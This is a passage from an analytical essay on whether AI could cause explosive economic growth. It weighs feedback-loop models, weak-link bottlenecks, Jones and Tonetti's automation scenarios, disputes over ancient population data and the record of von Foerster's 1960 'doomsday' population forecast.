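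The loop may be weaker than the equation suggests because many copies of a poor researcher aren't the same as a good one. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) rejects this as implausible and splits progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, how much AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing. I think the paper is right on the most important point, since greater efficiency is like population growth for the AI researchers, but it doesn't help with a task that none of them can do. A measured value of 0.85 for software efficiency therefore isn't enough to show that automated research would explode, because capability would also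 have to keep up.

### Explosions that take time

Even when returns are strong, each round of the feedback loop takes time, because somebody has to train the next model or build the next chip before it can help with the one after. Ord calls this the generation time and shows that it determines whether growth can become infinite. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can then still be faster than any exponential, but it never becomes infinite.

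Growth can reach infinity only if the rounds shorten quickly enough for an endless series of them to fit into a limited time. Rounds of 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, each half as long as the last, would fit into two years. If the rounds instead took 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, with the nth taking 1/n of a year, their total length would grow without limit, even if each brought a much larger improvement than the last. This problem doesn't appear in the continuous equations that growth theorists use, because the gains in them feed back instantly.

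Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it more plausible that an explosion would go through stages. Progress would speed up while AI replaced slow human steps, settle at a fast exponential rate once the remaining steps couldn't get any shorter, and flatten out as the systems approached some limit. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect friction to make progress follow an S-curve, though nobody knows where the curve would bend.

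This is a good reason to ignore any date a model gives for infinite output, but a poor reason to dismiss growth of 30% a year. At that rate, output would take more than two and a half years to double, and many feedback loops are shorter than that. Ord also points out that AI could be dangerous without any explosion, because a constant tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of progress into every year.

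His result makes it harder to predict an explosion from returns measured today. In the simple equation, one measurement is enough because the exponent never changes. If the equation can take other forms, the outcome depends on returns at levels of ability that nobody has reached, and strong returns now may weaken later, or weak ones strengthen. Measuring returns above the threshold is therefore some evidence for an explosion, but projecting those returns to higher levels of ability still means extrapolating a trend.

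### Which premises history supports

Historical evidence, including Kremer's comparison of regions cut off by rising seas, gives reasonable support to the claim that higher output once led to more people, and more people to more ideas. The claim that this feedback loop later broke has better support, because birth rates in rich countries fell as incomes rose. Models that assume the loop still works also predict faster growth after 1960 than actually occurred, as we would expect if it had broken.

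It is harder to show that the broken loop ended the acceleration, because ideas might instead have become much harder to find. Charles Jones chose a *φ* of 0.5 in a model of the last ten thousand years, while twentieth-century American data gives about −2. Davidson replies that, with either value, growth in these models accelerates if output brings more people and is steady if population grows at a constant rate regardless of output. He concludes that the demographic transition mattered more than ideas becoming harder to find.

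The margin is smaller than this suggests. In Kremer's model, with *φ* at −2.1, growth accelerates only if the exponent on labour is above about 0.68. Kremer's high estimate for land's share of output was a third, which leaves about 0.67 for labour. If land's share was that high, the growing difficulty of finding ideas would have been enough to stop the acceleration. I still think the transition better explains why the acceleration stopped, since a somewhat lower share for land is just as reasonable. The doubt also matters less for the future, because land is a small part of a modern economy and the case in which machines do all the work already assumes that ideas are as hard to find as they were in the twentieth century.

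History can't support the models' most important premise, that machines will be able to do nearly all work. People have automated a great deal of work in farms, factories and offices since 1900, but growth in the richest countries hasn't sped up. The models predict this for partial automation, so it doesn't count against them, but it doesn't confirm their predictions for full automation either. The economist William Nordhaus looked in American data up to 2014 for early signs of a growth explosion, such as a rising share of income going to capital. Five of his seven tests gave evidence against an approaching explosion, and the other two suggested one in about 2100 if the trends continued. Davidson took this as a reason to doubt explosive growth before 2040, but as almost no evidence about the decades after.

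Even if machines could do the work, these models leave out obstacles that might keep growth below 30% a year, such as regulation, the time it takes to mine and move materials, or experiments that can't be sped up. Davidson thought it less likely than not that one of these obstacles would keep growth that low, but said he had spent very little time on the question. Large countries have grown at 10% a year while catching up with richer ones, and some businesses grow at 30%, but neither is much like the whole world economy growing at 30%.

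In 2021, Davidson had widely differing estimates of when AI would match people. A survey of AI researchers gave about a 30% or a 60% chance of full automation by 2080, depending on the question's wording. Cotra's comparison with the computing power of the brain gave about a 70% chance of human-level AI by then, and Davidson's own comparison with earlier research efforts gave about 15%. Growth models don't show which estimate is right. Someone who accepts every equation in this section but thinks 15% is about right should expect ordinary or slowing growth for most of this century.

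## The case that growth will stay steady or speed up slowly

Many economists expect growth to stay close to its present rate for decades, even if AI becomes very capable. Their best-known evidence is that US output per person has grown about 2% a year since 1870. Charles Jones, who proposed semi-endogenous growth theory, makes the case in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), an essay in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. Over that period, Americans adopted electricity, the internal combustion engine, aeroplanes, antibiotics, transistors, personal computers and the internet. Several of these made researchers more productive, yet none visibly changed the long-run growth rate. On the blog Conversable Economist, Timothy Taylor, the journal's managing editor, asks what someone in 1970 would have predicted on hearing that computing power would become 100 million times cheaper. Few would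 have guessed that growth would stay at 2%.

Steady growth is still only a trend by Popper's definition. Jones suggests that the great inventions may have kept growth from slowing, in which case AI may be the latest one and keep growth at 2% for a while longer. He calls this view pessimistic but possible. It explains the past well, since ideas have been getting harder to find. As a forecast, though, it requires AI to be about as useful as electricity was, and the growth record alone gives no reason to expect that.

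The historical record shows that one input can improve enormously while total output hardly responds. Economists who expect slow change can explain this, and their explanation is a much better argument than the 2% trend line.

### Weak links

In Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of economic development, production is a chain of essential tasks, and a failure in any one of them can ruin the result, however well people do the others. He named the theory after the rubber seals that stiffened in the cold and caused the space shuttle Challenger to explode in 1986. Economists call the tasks that limit total output weak links.

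Critics of explosive growth had often mentioned bottlenecks without calculating how much growth they would allow, as *Explosive growth from AI automation* complained in 2023. The calculation is short. Suppose that total output *Y* depends on two groups of tasks, which produce *a* and *b*:

*Y*^(−*r*) = *a*^(−*r*) + *b*^(−*r*), where *r* = (1 − *σ*) ÷ *σ*

Here *σ* (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At *σ* = 0.5, *r* is 1, so 1/*Y* = 1/*a* + 1/*b*. If *a* and *b* are both 2, output is 1. If machines raise *a* to 20, output rises only to about 1.8. Even if they make *a* infinite, output is only 2.

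The general result follows in three steps:

1. When *a* becomes infinite, *a*^(−*r*) falls to zero and drops out of the sum.
2. In a competitive economy, that term's share of the sum equals the share *s* of all income that goes to those tasks. So *Y*^(−*r*) falls to (1 − *s*) times its old value.
3. Solving for *Y*, output rises by a factor of (1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(*σ* ÷ (1 − *σ*)).

The table gives this factor for different parts of the economy.

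| Part of the economy that becomes infinitely productive | *σ* = 0.2 | *σ* = 0.3 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| One half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Software is about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2% if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and by less than 1% if it is 0.3. Cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer, might be a third of the economy. Making all of it infinitely productive would raise output by about 19% at an elasticity of 0.3, but more than triple it at 0.75. Jones's essay also gets 19%, but it puts the share at a half, which corresponds to an elasticity of 0.2.

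These are one-off gains. If the 19% arrived over ten years, it would add a little under two percentage points a year to growth and then stop. At an elasticity of 0.5, the gain from a third of the economy would add about four points a year for the decade, a very large increase but still far from explosive growth.

The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the elasticity. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites a review of many studies of how easily machines replace workers, which found an average elasticity of 0.3. More recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. In these studies, firms can automate new tasks as prices change, which makes replacement look easier, so the elasticity between fixed tasks should be even lower.

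Computers provide more direct evidence. The share of American business income going to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If cheap computing could easily replace other inputs, that share would have kept growing. Jones also points to radiologists. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them, but there are now more of them and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of the job.

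The formula keeps the output of all other tasks fixed, as if the people who used to do cognitive work did nothing afterwards. If they were half of the workforce and could do the remaining jobs equally well, the labour in those jobs would double. At an elasticity of 0.3, output would then rise by about 48% instead of 19%. Output would still have a ceiling, though, as long as some essential work depends on people.

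### Seventy years of automation

Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti tried to measure how much past growth came from automation. They used American data on output, labour and capital for the private business sector from 1950 to 2023, for farming from 1950 to 2021, and for computers, motor vehicles, retail and software from 1987 to 2017. In their model, a firm automates a task once machines can do it more cheaply than people. The two cost the same at the moment of the switch, so the switch itself brings no gain. The gain comes afterwards, because the machines improve at the task much faster than people would have.

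Official statistics don't record what fraction of tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research, an AI tool that searches sources and writes reports, to list 100 to 150 essential tasks for each sector. Each had to be a task that people could do and that the sector needed both in 1950 and today. The tool then estimated how far firms had automated each task in each decade. By its estimates, machines did 33% of tasks in private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. At that rate, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

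Jones and Tonetti called this a "heroic" measurement. They also made one key assumption, that the tasks firms automate next need, on average, at least as much labour as the other tasks people still do. They defend it with Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that machines tend to find easy what people find hard. The calculation for private business then goes as follows:

1. The productivity of labour as a whole, adjusted for its share of income, grew by 2.3% a year. It rises when people get better at their tasks, and also when machines take over some tasks and the same people concentrate on fewer.
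2. With 1.7% of tasks switching each year and an elasticity of 0.3, concentration alone accounts for 1.7 ÷ 0.7, or about 2.4%.
3. That leaves roughly −0.1% a year for people getting better at given tasks, together with every other source of productivity growth.
4. Total factor productivity, the part of output that more labour and capital don't explain, grew by 1.2% a year. Nearly all of it must therefore have come from better machines. Machines receive about 35% of income, so they must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

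If firms had automated no new tasks after 1950 but existing machines had kept improving, at least 87% of this productivity growth would not have happened. Tasks already automated would have become extremely cheap, but the rest of the economy would have limited output.

This is a plausible account of the twentieth century, and it explains how enormous progress in machines could produce only 2% growth. But the measurement is fragile. When Jones and Tonetti halved the automation rate that ChatGPT gave them, the minimum gap between machines and people fell from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary. For now, the size of the gap depends on ChatGPT's estimates of past automation.

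### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti then used these figures to model the future. In their model, research needs output as well as ideas, and the idea production function is the one other growth theorists use, with *φ* set to −2. Automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation. They ran the model with two settings and tried three long-run outcomes for each: machines eventually do every task, machines never manage the last 3% of tasks, or the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero without reaching it.

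In the slow scenario, machines keep improving relative to people as they have in private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and in 2060 people are 13% richer than if growth had stayed constant. The scenario has three possible endings. In one, growth eventually explodes because machines do everything. In another, 3% of tasks always need people, and growth eventually falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. The three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so it is hard to test one against another.

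In the fast scenario, the whole economy improves as quickly as the computer industry did from 1987 to 2017, when machines improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and reaches nearly 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. The explosion still takes about forty years, compared with six years in the model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, which starts from fully automated software research.

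The fast scenario starts with growth of 4.2% around 2020, but American output per person has since grown much more slowly, so the scenario's dates need some adjustment. If the change began in 2026, the same forty years would end in the mid-2060s.

The difference between the scenarios comes down to a number, Φ, which measures how strongly new ideas lead to further ideas by raising output and research spending. If the share of human tasks shrinks without vanishing, growth explodes when Φ is above 1. Below 1, it settles at

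Φ × *n* ÷ (1 − Φ)

where *n* is the growth rate of the population. Φ is 2.06 in the fast scenario and 0.95 in the slow one. With 1% population growth, the slow economy is therefore heading for growth of 19% a year, though it approaches that rate very slowly because Φ is so close to 1. Small changes matter a great deal here. At 0.9, growth would settle at 9%, and at 0.97 at 32%. If population stopped growing, growth would fade away at any value below 1.

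The model that best supports slow growth implies a long delay followed by something its authors can't predict, rather than growth that stays at 2%.

The delay remained through several revisions of the model. In January, with an elasticity of 0.5, Jones and Tonetti's model had output 4% above trend in 2040 and 19% above in 2060. Φ was 1.40, so growth did explode, but after about 178 years. In March they lowered the elasticity to 0.3, which gave the results above. In Jones's slides from May, growth in the slow scenario was slightly faster, reaching 3% by about 2080. Growth in the fast scenario, which he now called "Moore's Law Everywhere", reached 13% by 2040. The slow scenario gives similar results for the next few decades in every version, partly because the economists fit each version to the same historical data.

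### Estimates for the next ten years

Other estimates cover only the next decade. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years. He roughly multiplied the share of work that AI could take over by the average saving in cost. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and got 0.7 points a year. The gap shows how much such estimates depend on guesses about which tasks AI will do and how much it will save. Neither estimate is much use for predicting growth in 2050, because today's AI is a poor guide to what firms will be using by then.

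World growth hasn't visibly sped up, and the International Monetary Fund expects it to be slightly slower in 2026 than in 2025. Growth at this pace fits Acemoglu's estimate and the slow scenario, but it also fits a forecast in which growth changes little until AI can do most jobs and then rises quickly. It is evidence against the view that the AI systems of the past few years would have noticeably sped up growth by now.

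### Whether past automation is a guide to AI

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how fast AI will progress. Weak links are a large part of that disagreement. The most serious replies to the weak-links argument accept that weak links exist, but doubt that the automation of the past seventy years shows how quickly AI will remove them.

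Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, pointed out that there is little in Jones and Tonetti's model that is specific to AI. Coey suggested several changes:

- Inventors could aim their work at the bottlenecks. In the model, a new idea helps with every task according to a fixed pattern.
- AI could improve AI. The model has one stock of ideas, with no separate loop for AI research.
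- A stock of digital workers could grow much faster than the human population.
- Better machines could help people with the tasks they still do. In the model, each task goes either to people or to machines.
- The model's parameters may not be invariant, meaning that they may change when the technology does. AI might help scientists to find and combine earlier work, for example, which would raise *φ*.

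The last of these matters most. With the other parameters of the slow scenario unchanged, raising *φ* from −2 to about −1.85 would push Φ above 1, and raising it to −1 would push Φ over 1.4. Nobody has measured *φ* nearly that precisely. If Φ were only just above 1, growth might still take a very long time to explode, but the slow scenario's long-run growth rate is unreliable.

Digital workers make less difference than they seem to, because the model already treats a machine that does a person's task as a full replacement. They add something only if they are better than other machines at the tasks that still need people, or cheaper to copy. Aiming research at bottlenecks is also only partly new. Firms have always had good reason to automate expensive labour, so the historical rate already includes much of that effort. But AI companies are now spending heavily on a technology they hope will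 do every remaining task, which has no precedent in the data. Coey accepted that suggesting such changes is far easier than building a model that includes them.

Peter McCluskey objects more directly on his blog, Bayesian Investor. He thinks that about a decade ago AI moved from systems that each learned one task to systems whose learning carries over between tasks, so the old rate of automation no longer applies. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show the effect. He expects robots that can do general labour about as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% by 2040. He attributes nearly all of his disagreement with Jones to the slow scenario having no such robots until the 2040s or later.

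Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people may do for several more decades: helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. McCluskey predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at whichever of these the economy needs to grow. His main evidence is that the length of the tasks AI can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR, is growing rapidly. He claims that this pattern will carry over to physical work. That is possible, but the trend in computer tasks isn't enough to show that it will hold for wiring or nursing, partly because robots have to be built and can't be copied over the internet like software.

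McCluskey is right that human tasks stop holding back the economy once machines can do everything. But he also expects other weak links after 2030, such as energy, and the same formula applies to them. Suppose that land, energy and materials made up a tenth of the economy and nobody could produce any more of them. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, making everything else infinitely productive would multiply output by only about 2.7. People can build more power stations, so energy is a temporary limit, but they can't make more land. Taylor adds that organisations and politics may adapt slowly.

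Jones and Tonetti's calibration seems reasonable for AI that keeps taking over tasks at something like the historical pace. It is much less informative about AI that can learn almost any job, because they have no data on such a technology and even their fast scenario only treats the whole economy like the computer industry. They make the kind of conditional forecast Popper recommended, that if machines keep improving relative to people as they have since 1950, growth will rise slowly. The weak point is the condition, which itself assumes that a trend in automation will continue. AI broke a long trend in mathematics in 2026, but people had chosen most of the problems, which fits Jones's remark that people must still decide which hypothesis to test.

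Slow growth would leave more time to prepare, but not necessarily for every danger. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde summarises a talk that the two economists gave in February and says the delay may give people time to deal with inequality and with the risk that AI destroys humanity. Jones's essay is less reassuring about risk, because an economy needs nearly all its links to be strong before it gets most of the benefits of AI, while someone who wants to do harm needs to break only one. An AI that is very good at software could help an attacker break into a bank or a virus laboratory long before it could raise growth by even a percentage point.

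## Whether the past shows one accelerating process or several breaks

Predicting a new leap because growth has sped up for ten thousand years assumes that the acceleration was one process with a lasting cause. If growth instead jumped once or twice, for reasons specific to farming and industry, there may be no ongoing process to produce another leap. Data from the last two centuries can't settle this, because everyone agrees that growth rose then. The useful evidence comes from before about 1700, for which the figures are least reliable.

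### How historians estimate ancient output

Roodman's earliest output figures are population estimates multiplied by a subsistence income taken from the economic historian Angus Maddison, so they can be no more reliable than the population estimates.

In *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, Newberry (2023) compared six population datasets and called the method behind all of them "educated guess-work". At best, researchers add up regional estimates that draw on ancient censuses or on how many people a kind of farming could feed. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose 1978 atlas is the most widely used source, partly based their estimate of world population before 10,000 BCE on the density of present-day gorillas. They half-jokingly admitted that they sometimes pulled numbers out of the sky.

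The datasets agree fairly well, but their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems because they share sources. Kremer, Maddison and the compilers of HYDE, a database that climate modellers use, all took figures from McEvedy and Jones, who had relied heavily on work from the 1940s. HYDE's compilers estimate that its figures could be off by 100% in either direction for 10,000 BCE, 75% for the year 1, 25% for 1700 and 1% for 2000.

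The income estimates also have problems. The economist Brad De Long noticed that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, income rose by about $1,165 for each percentage point increase in population growth. He used this relationship to calculate incomes back to a million BCE. Roodman objected that the relationship came from a period when people were escaping subsistence, so it may not apply to one when nearly everyone lived close to subsistence. He instead assumed that income rose and fell with population between the dates Maddison covered. In his series, average income therefore falls slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think the Black Death made surviving Europeans richer.

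A small error in one population estimate can change whether early growth appears to have sped up. *Modeling the Pre-Industrial Roots of Modern Super-Exponential Population Growth* (Stutz 2014) gives a range of 170 to 300 million for the population in the year 1. The table assumes a population of four million in 10,000 BCE and 420 million in 1500, and shows average growth before and after the year 1.

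| Population in the year 1 | Growth per year, 10,000 BCE to 1 | Growth per year, 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 0.037% | 0.060% |
| 230 million | 0.041% | 0.040% |
| 300 million | 0.043% | 0.022% |

The growth rate rose by more than half with the lowest estimate and fell by half with the highest. The guess for 10,000 BCE matters much less, since doubling it would lower the first growth rate by only 0.007 percentage points.

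Roodman checked whether errors in the ancient data affected his projected date by moving all the early figures up or down together. That check would miss the case in the table, where one figure in the middle is wrong and the others are about right.

### Garfinkel's test of the accelerating curve

In *Does economic history point toward a singularity* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel tested what he called the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis, that from the start of farming until the twentieth century the world economy's growth rate tended to rise in proportion to its size. He found "very little empirical support" for it. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all came from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

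He also ran regressions on the old figures, for what they were worth:

1. He assumed that population growth depends on population *P* as *a* × *P*^*b*, so *b* does the same job as *B* in Roodman's equation.
2. Using data up to 1700, he got a range for *b* from about −0.2 to 0.5. That excludes Kremer's value of 1 but not 0, which would mean no acceleration.
3. He then gave longer intervals more weight, which made *b* clearly positive for most of the period. This depended mainly on one observation, the growth between 10,000 and 5000 BCE, when farming began. Without it, *b* was again indistinguishable from zero until about the Industrial Revolution.

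Garfinkel stopped before the industrial era because any large, lasting rise in growth produces a positive *b*. If population hadn't grown at all before 1700 and had then grown by 2% a year, a regression on the whole period would give a clearly positive *b*, although growth changed only once. Kremer's estimate of about 1 for the full series could therefore reflect either a long acceleration or a single jump.

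### The evidence from radiocarbon dates

Archaeologists also estimate ancient populations by counting how many dated remains, such as charcoal and bones, a region has from each period, since more people leave more remains. They correct the counts for remains that decayed. Garfinkel thought economists had not analysed these datasets before. In many regions the counts show a large surge over a relatively short period, which archaeologists often attribute to the start of intensive farming, and then a flat stretch or a decline. Over the few thousand years around a surge, growth was about as fast as in the usual estimates for the years 1 to 1500. If that is right, growth may not have risen much between early farming and the Middle Ages.

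This is the best evidence against a steady acceleration that doesn't come from McEvedy and Jones. Roodman called it his favourite part of Garfinkel's paper and thought it suggested that farming brought distinct accelerations in different regions. But it is weak, because Garfinkel relied on published graphs and did no statistical analysis of the counts. He thought there was about a one-in-three chance that they provide almost no evidence about which view is right.

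In his reply, the AI researcher Paul Christiano distrusted counts of remains from periods when people were changing how they lived and what they made, since farmers may leave more behind than foragers. He also noted that the surges came at different times in different places, and that nobody had explained why farming became "intensive" at those moments. Random growth around a smooth trend also produces surges, and anyone can mark the start of one as a new period afterwards. Garfinkel agreed that dates chosen this way would be suspicious, but did not know whether archaeologists had chosen them that way.

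Genetic evidence helps even less. Newberry cites a genetic study that found that population grew five times as fast after people invented farming. Garfinkel also looked at genetic estimates, until a commenter pointed out that they measure "effective" population size, roughly how many ancestors contributed to today's gene pool. If one tribe wiped out another and then multiplied, the effective population could fall while the number of people rose. Garfinkel agreed that such data probably can't show how total population changed.

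### Roodman's and Christiano's replies

Roodman's main objection was that Garfinkel had mostly tested the wrong claim, that *B* equals Kremer's value of 1. The curve reaches infinity with any *B* above zero. Garfinkel agreed that *B* being above zero was the more important hypothesis, and that his paper had moved confusingly between the two.

Garfinkel's range runs from slightly below zero to 0.5, and Roodman's estimate for population, about 0.5, is at the top of that range. The early data therefore count against Kremer's exact version, but they barely help distinguish Roodman's curve from no acceleration.

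Roodman also asked modellers to state how they expect the errors, the gaps between the curve and the data, to behave. Without such a requirement any curve fits, so he thought a claim that growth was "roughly proportional" to output couldn't fail a test. The usual requirement is that errors be independent, so that a value above the curve doesn't make the next one more likely to be above it too. A wrong model tends to violate this by leaving long runs of errors in one direction. Garfinkel also accepted the need for explicit errors, though he gave little weight to any result from such poor data that depended on the choice of statistical method.

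Christiano accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 were too unreliable to show acceleration. He thought this removed one piece of evidence for a continuous process but did not weaken the rest of the case. A model of history as three exponential eras needs three growth rates and two transition dates, plus any parameters for random variation. Roodman's equation has four parameters, including the one for random shocks. A model with more parameters will usually fit better even if it is wrong, and any particular set of rates and dates was unlikely in advance. Christiano added that people take the three-era model seriously only because of a folk sense that there were two revolutions, which is no more rigorous than the population guesses Garfinkel rejected.

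This is a good reason not to prefer the three eras just because they fit the data, but it doesn't show that history was simple. Garfinkel replied that historians draw on much more than estimates of world output, even if they disagree on many points. He doubted that one equation with fixed parameters could describe foragers, farmers and factory workers alike. He also thought that when something has recently started to grow much faster, the cause is more often a one-time change than a process accelerating toward infinity.

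Garfinkel argues for a break by pointing to what changed around the Industrial Revolution. Before it, nearly all energy for work came from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned. Coal removed that limit. In the economic historian Robert Allen's account, expanding trade raised English wages, and England also had cheap coal, so inventing machines to replace workers was profitable there when it had not been elsewhere. The location of the Industrial Revolution doesn't fit Kremer's theory well. China had about thirty times as many people as Britain, but by one set of estimates its industry shrank by half between 1600 and 1840 and income per person fell by about a quarter.

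Christiano regarded this as noise. Five hundred years is a short time on the scale of the model, so China might have industrialised a few centuries later. Roodman's simulations allow for delays like that. In runs starting from 10,000 BCE, the median run reached infinity in 1527, and about a quarter took off before the year 1. But the model's consistency with an Industrial Revolution around 1800 is weak evidence for it, because it would also have been consistent with one in Roman times.

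Christiano was more willing to believe in a break at the start of farming. Total food was the food people found plus the food they produced, and production could grow while the amount found stayed about the same. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of an economy grows at 5% a year and the rest at 0.1%, so the whole grows at 0.15%. A century later, the fast part is more than half of the economy and the whole grows at about 2.8%. Someone who saw only the totals would probably look for a revolution, even though neither part's growth rate had changed.

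Anton Howes, a historian of the Industrial Revolution, argued in the same discussion that each invention gives a limited boost that fades as adoption spreads, and that a boost to a small sector barely affects the total. One seemingly smooth curve may be made up of many such boosts, bunched together in some periods and far apart in others. On this view, whether there was "one process" depends partly on how closely we look.

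### Roodman's surprise test

Roodman tested his model against each date from 1600 onwards. He fitted it only to earlier data, simulated thousands of paths forward to that date, and checked where the actual figure fell among them.

1. Fitted to data up to 1700, the model produced a range of possible values for 1820. Actual output was $741 billion, at the 95th percentile.
2. He added 1820 to the data and repeated the test for 1870, then did the same for 1913. Both values were above the 90th percentile, even though the model now included the earlier surprise.
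3. The four values since 1990 were all low.

If the model were right, the fourteen results would be spread evenly between 0 and 100 and independent of one another. The chance of three in a row above the 90th percentile somewhere among the fourteen would then be about 1%. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the earlier record implied.

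This is the strongest evidence in the debate against a single smooth process, partly because it comes from Roodman, who built the smooth model, and partly because it relies on fairly good modern figures. It doesn't show that there were exactly two revolutions, though. Christiano pointed out that Roodman's model treats shocks as independent, although stagnation is probably more likely after a stagnant period. A process with long good and bad spells could have produced both the nineteenth century and the slowdown since 1960. The current slowdown might then last a long time, which makes Roodman's date of 2047 even less reliable. Hanson's separate modes don't explain the slowdown either.

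### What each reading implies for the next century

Even if the past was one process, it needn't keep accelerating. Stutz used a model, adapted from one by J. E. Cohen, in which population growth raises the number of people the Earth can support. Growth speeds up as long as each extra person adds room for more than one other. Past a certain population size, each person adds less and growth slows. Stutz found that this model could reproduce the modern population explosion without a sudden break around 1800, and traced the explosion to much older cultural changes. He relied on the same uncertain estimates as other researchers, so this shows only that a break isn't needed to explain them. Andrey Korotayev also accepts that the past followed a simple accelerating curve, and interprets the date at which the curve would reach infinity as roughly the point where growth starts to slow.

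A history of separate breaks doesn't rule out another one. Roodman pointed out that Hanson's model of separate growth modes also predicts a very large jump within about a century, and that if each new mode came sooner and ran faster than the last, the sequence would approach infinity too. He criticized the model for having no theory behind it. Taken literally, it implies that the seeds of every later revolution already existed two million years ago and took time to become visible. Garfinkel thought someone who believed in two past jumps should still give more than a 50% chance to at least one more, though not by any particular date.

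Karnofsky, writing on Cold Takes, considered how his argument would change if better data showed that growth had not accelerated steadily. He would have to drop Roodman's projection, and Hanson's would be the natural replacement, though Karnofsky thought there was less reason to expect separate growth modes to follow a pattern. The models in which machines replace labour would lose only some historical support, so he thought his conclusions would survive with somewhat weaker arguments. That seems right for the claim that explosive growth is possible, but forecasts with a date would be weakened more than he suggests, because two past jumps are very little evidence of when a third would come.

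The forecast is weakest if the modern rise in growth was a one-off. One commenter on Garfinkel's post suggested that there may be a limited number of transformative inventions and that people found most of them in the past two hundred years. Growth would then fade as the remaining inventions ran out. Nothing in the data before 1700 counts against this, and the slowdown since 1960 fits it fairly well.

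Christiano's conclusion from the historical record was "maybe, maybe not". He still thought this was an important change from the common assumption that the future will resemble the recent past, and said it mostly led him to look at what was happening in technology.

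## How earlier growth extrapolations have fared

The historical record is consistent with both another leap and a long plateau, but we can also judge growth extrapolations by how earlier ones turned out. The closest precedent for Roodman's forecast is a hyperbolic curve that three researchers fitted to world population in 1960. The curve reached infinity in November 2026, so we can now compare the whole forecast with the actual population.

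### The formula that put doomsday in 2026

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), a short paper in *Science*, began with the standard idea in biology that growth slows as a population gets denser and its members compete for food, roughly as happens with fruit flies in milk bottles. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues thought people might be different because they can communicate, which lets them form coalitions and in effect play as one team against nature instead of competing. A bigger team might play better, so the growth rate might rise with the population.

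To test this, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s, leaving out any that seemed to be copies of others. They chose the constants that fitted best and got:

*N* = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

Here *N* is the population and *t* is the date. The exponent is so close to one that the population in any year is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left. Each doubling therefore takes about half of the remaining time. The curve typically differed from the data by 7%, which is a very good fit for rough estimates spanning two thousand years.

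The date 2026.87 falls in mid-November 2026, with a margin of error of five and a half years. The exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*.

Von Foerster and colleagues defended their doomsday date by calculating how closely earlier rulers could have predicted it using the same formula and the evidence available in their own times. Charlemagne could have come within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. The researchers calculated that they could get within about ten years themselves, since they had to extend their data by only 4%.

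The fitted dates were compared with the paper's own 1960 estimate, not with actual events, so their agreement does not test the forecast. It shows that the fitted date settled down as data accumulated, which can happen with a wrong curve too. The 4% figure is also misleading because it counts calendar years, while the last 4% of the curve contains infinitely many population doublings.

### How long the formula worked

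The table compares the formula with the actual population, in billions.

| Year | Formula | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 7% too low |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 12% too low |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 7% too low |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.7 | almost exact |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 12% too high |
| 2016 | 16.9 | 7.5 | more than double |
| 2022 | 37 | 8.0 | more than four times too high |

For over thirty years, world population stayed at or ahead of the forecast. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two checks published in *Science*, "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* found the population still slightly ahead in 1994, halfway to the forecast's doomsday date. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the forecast began to lose accuracy around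 1993.

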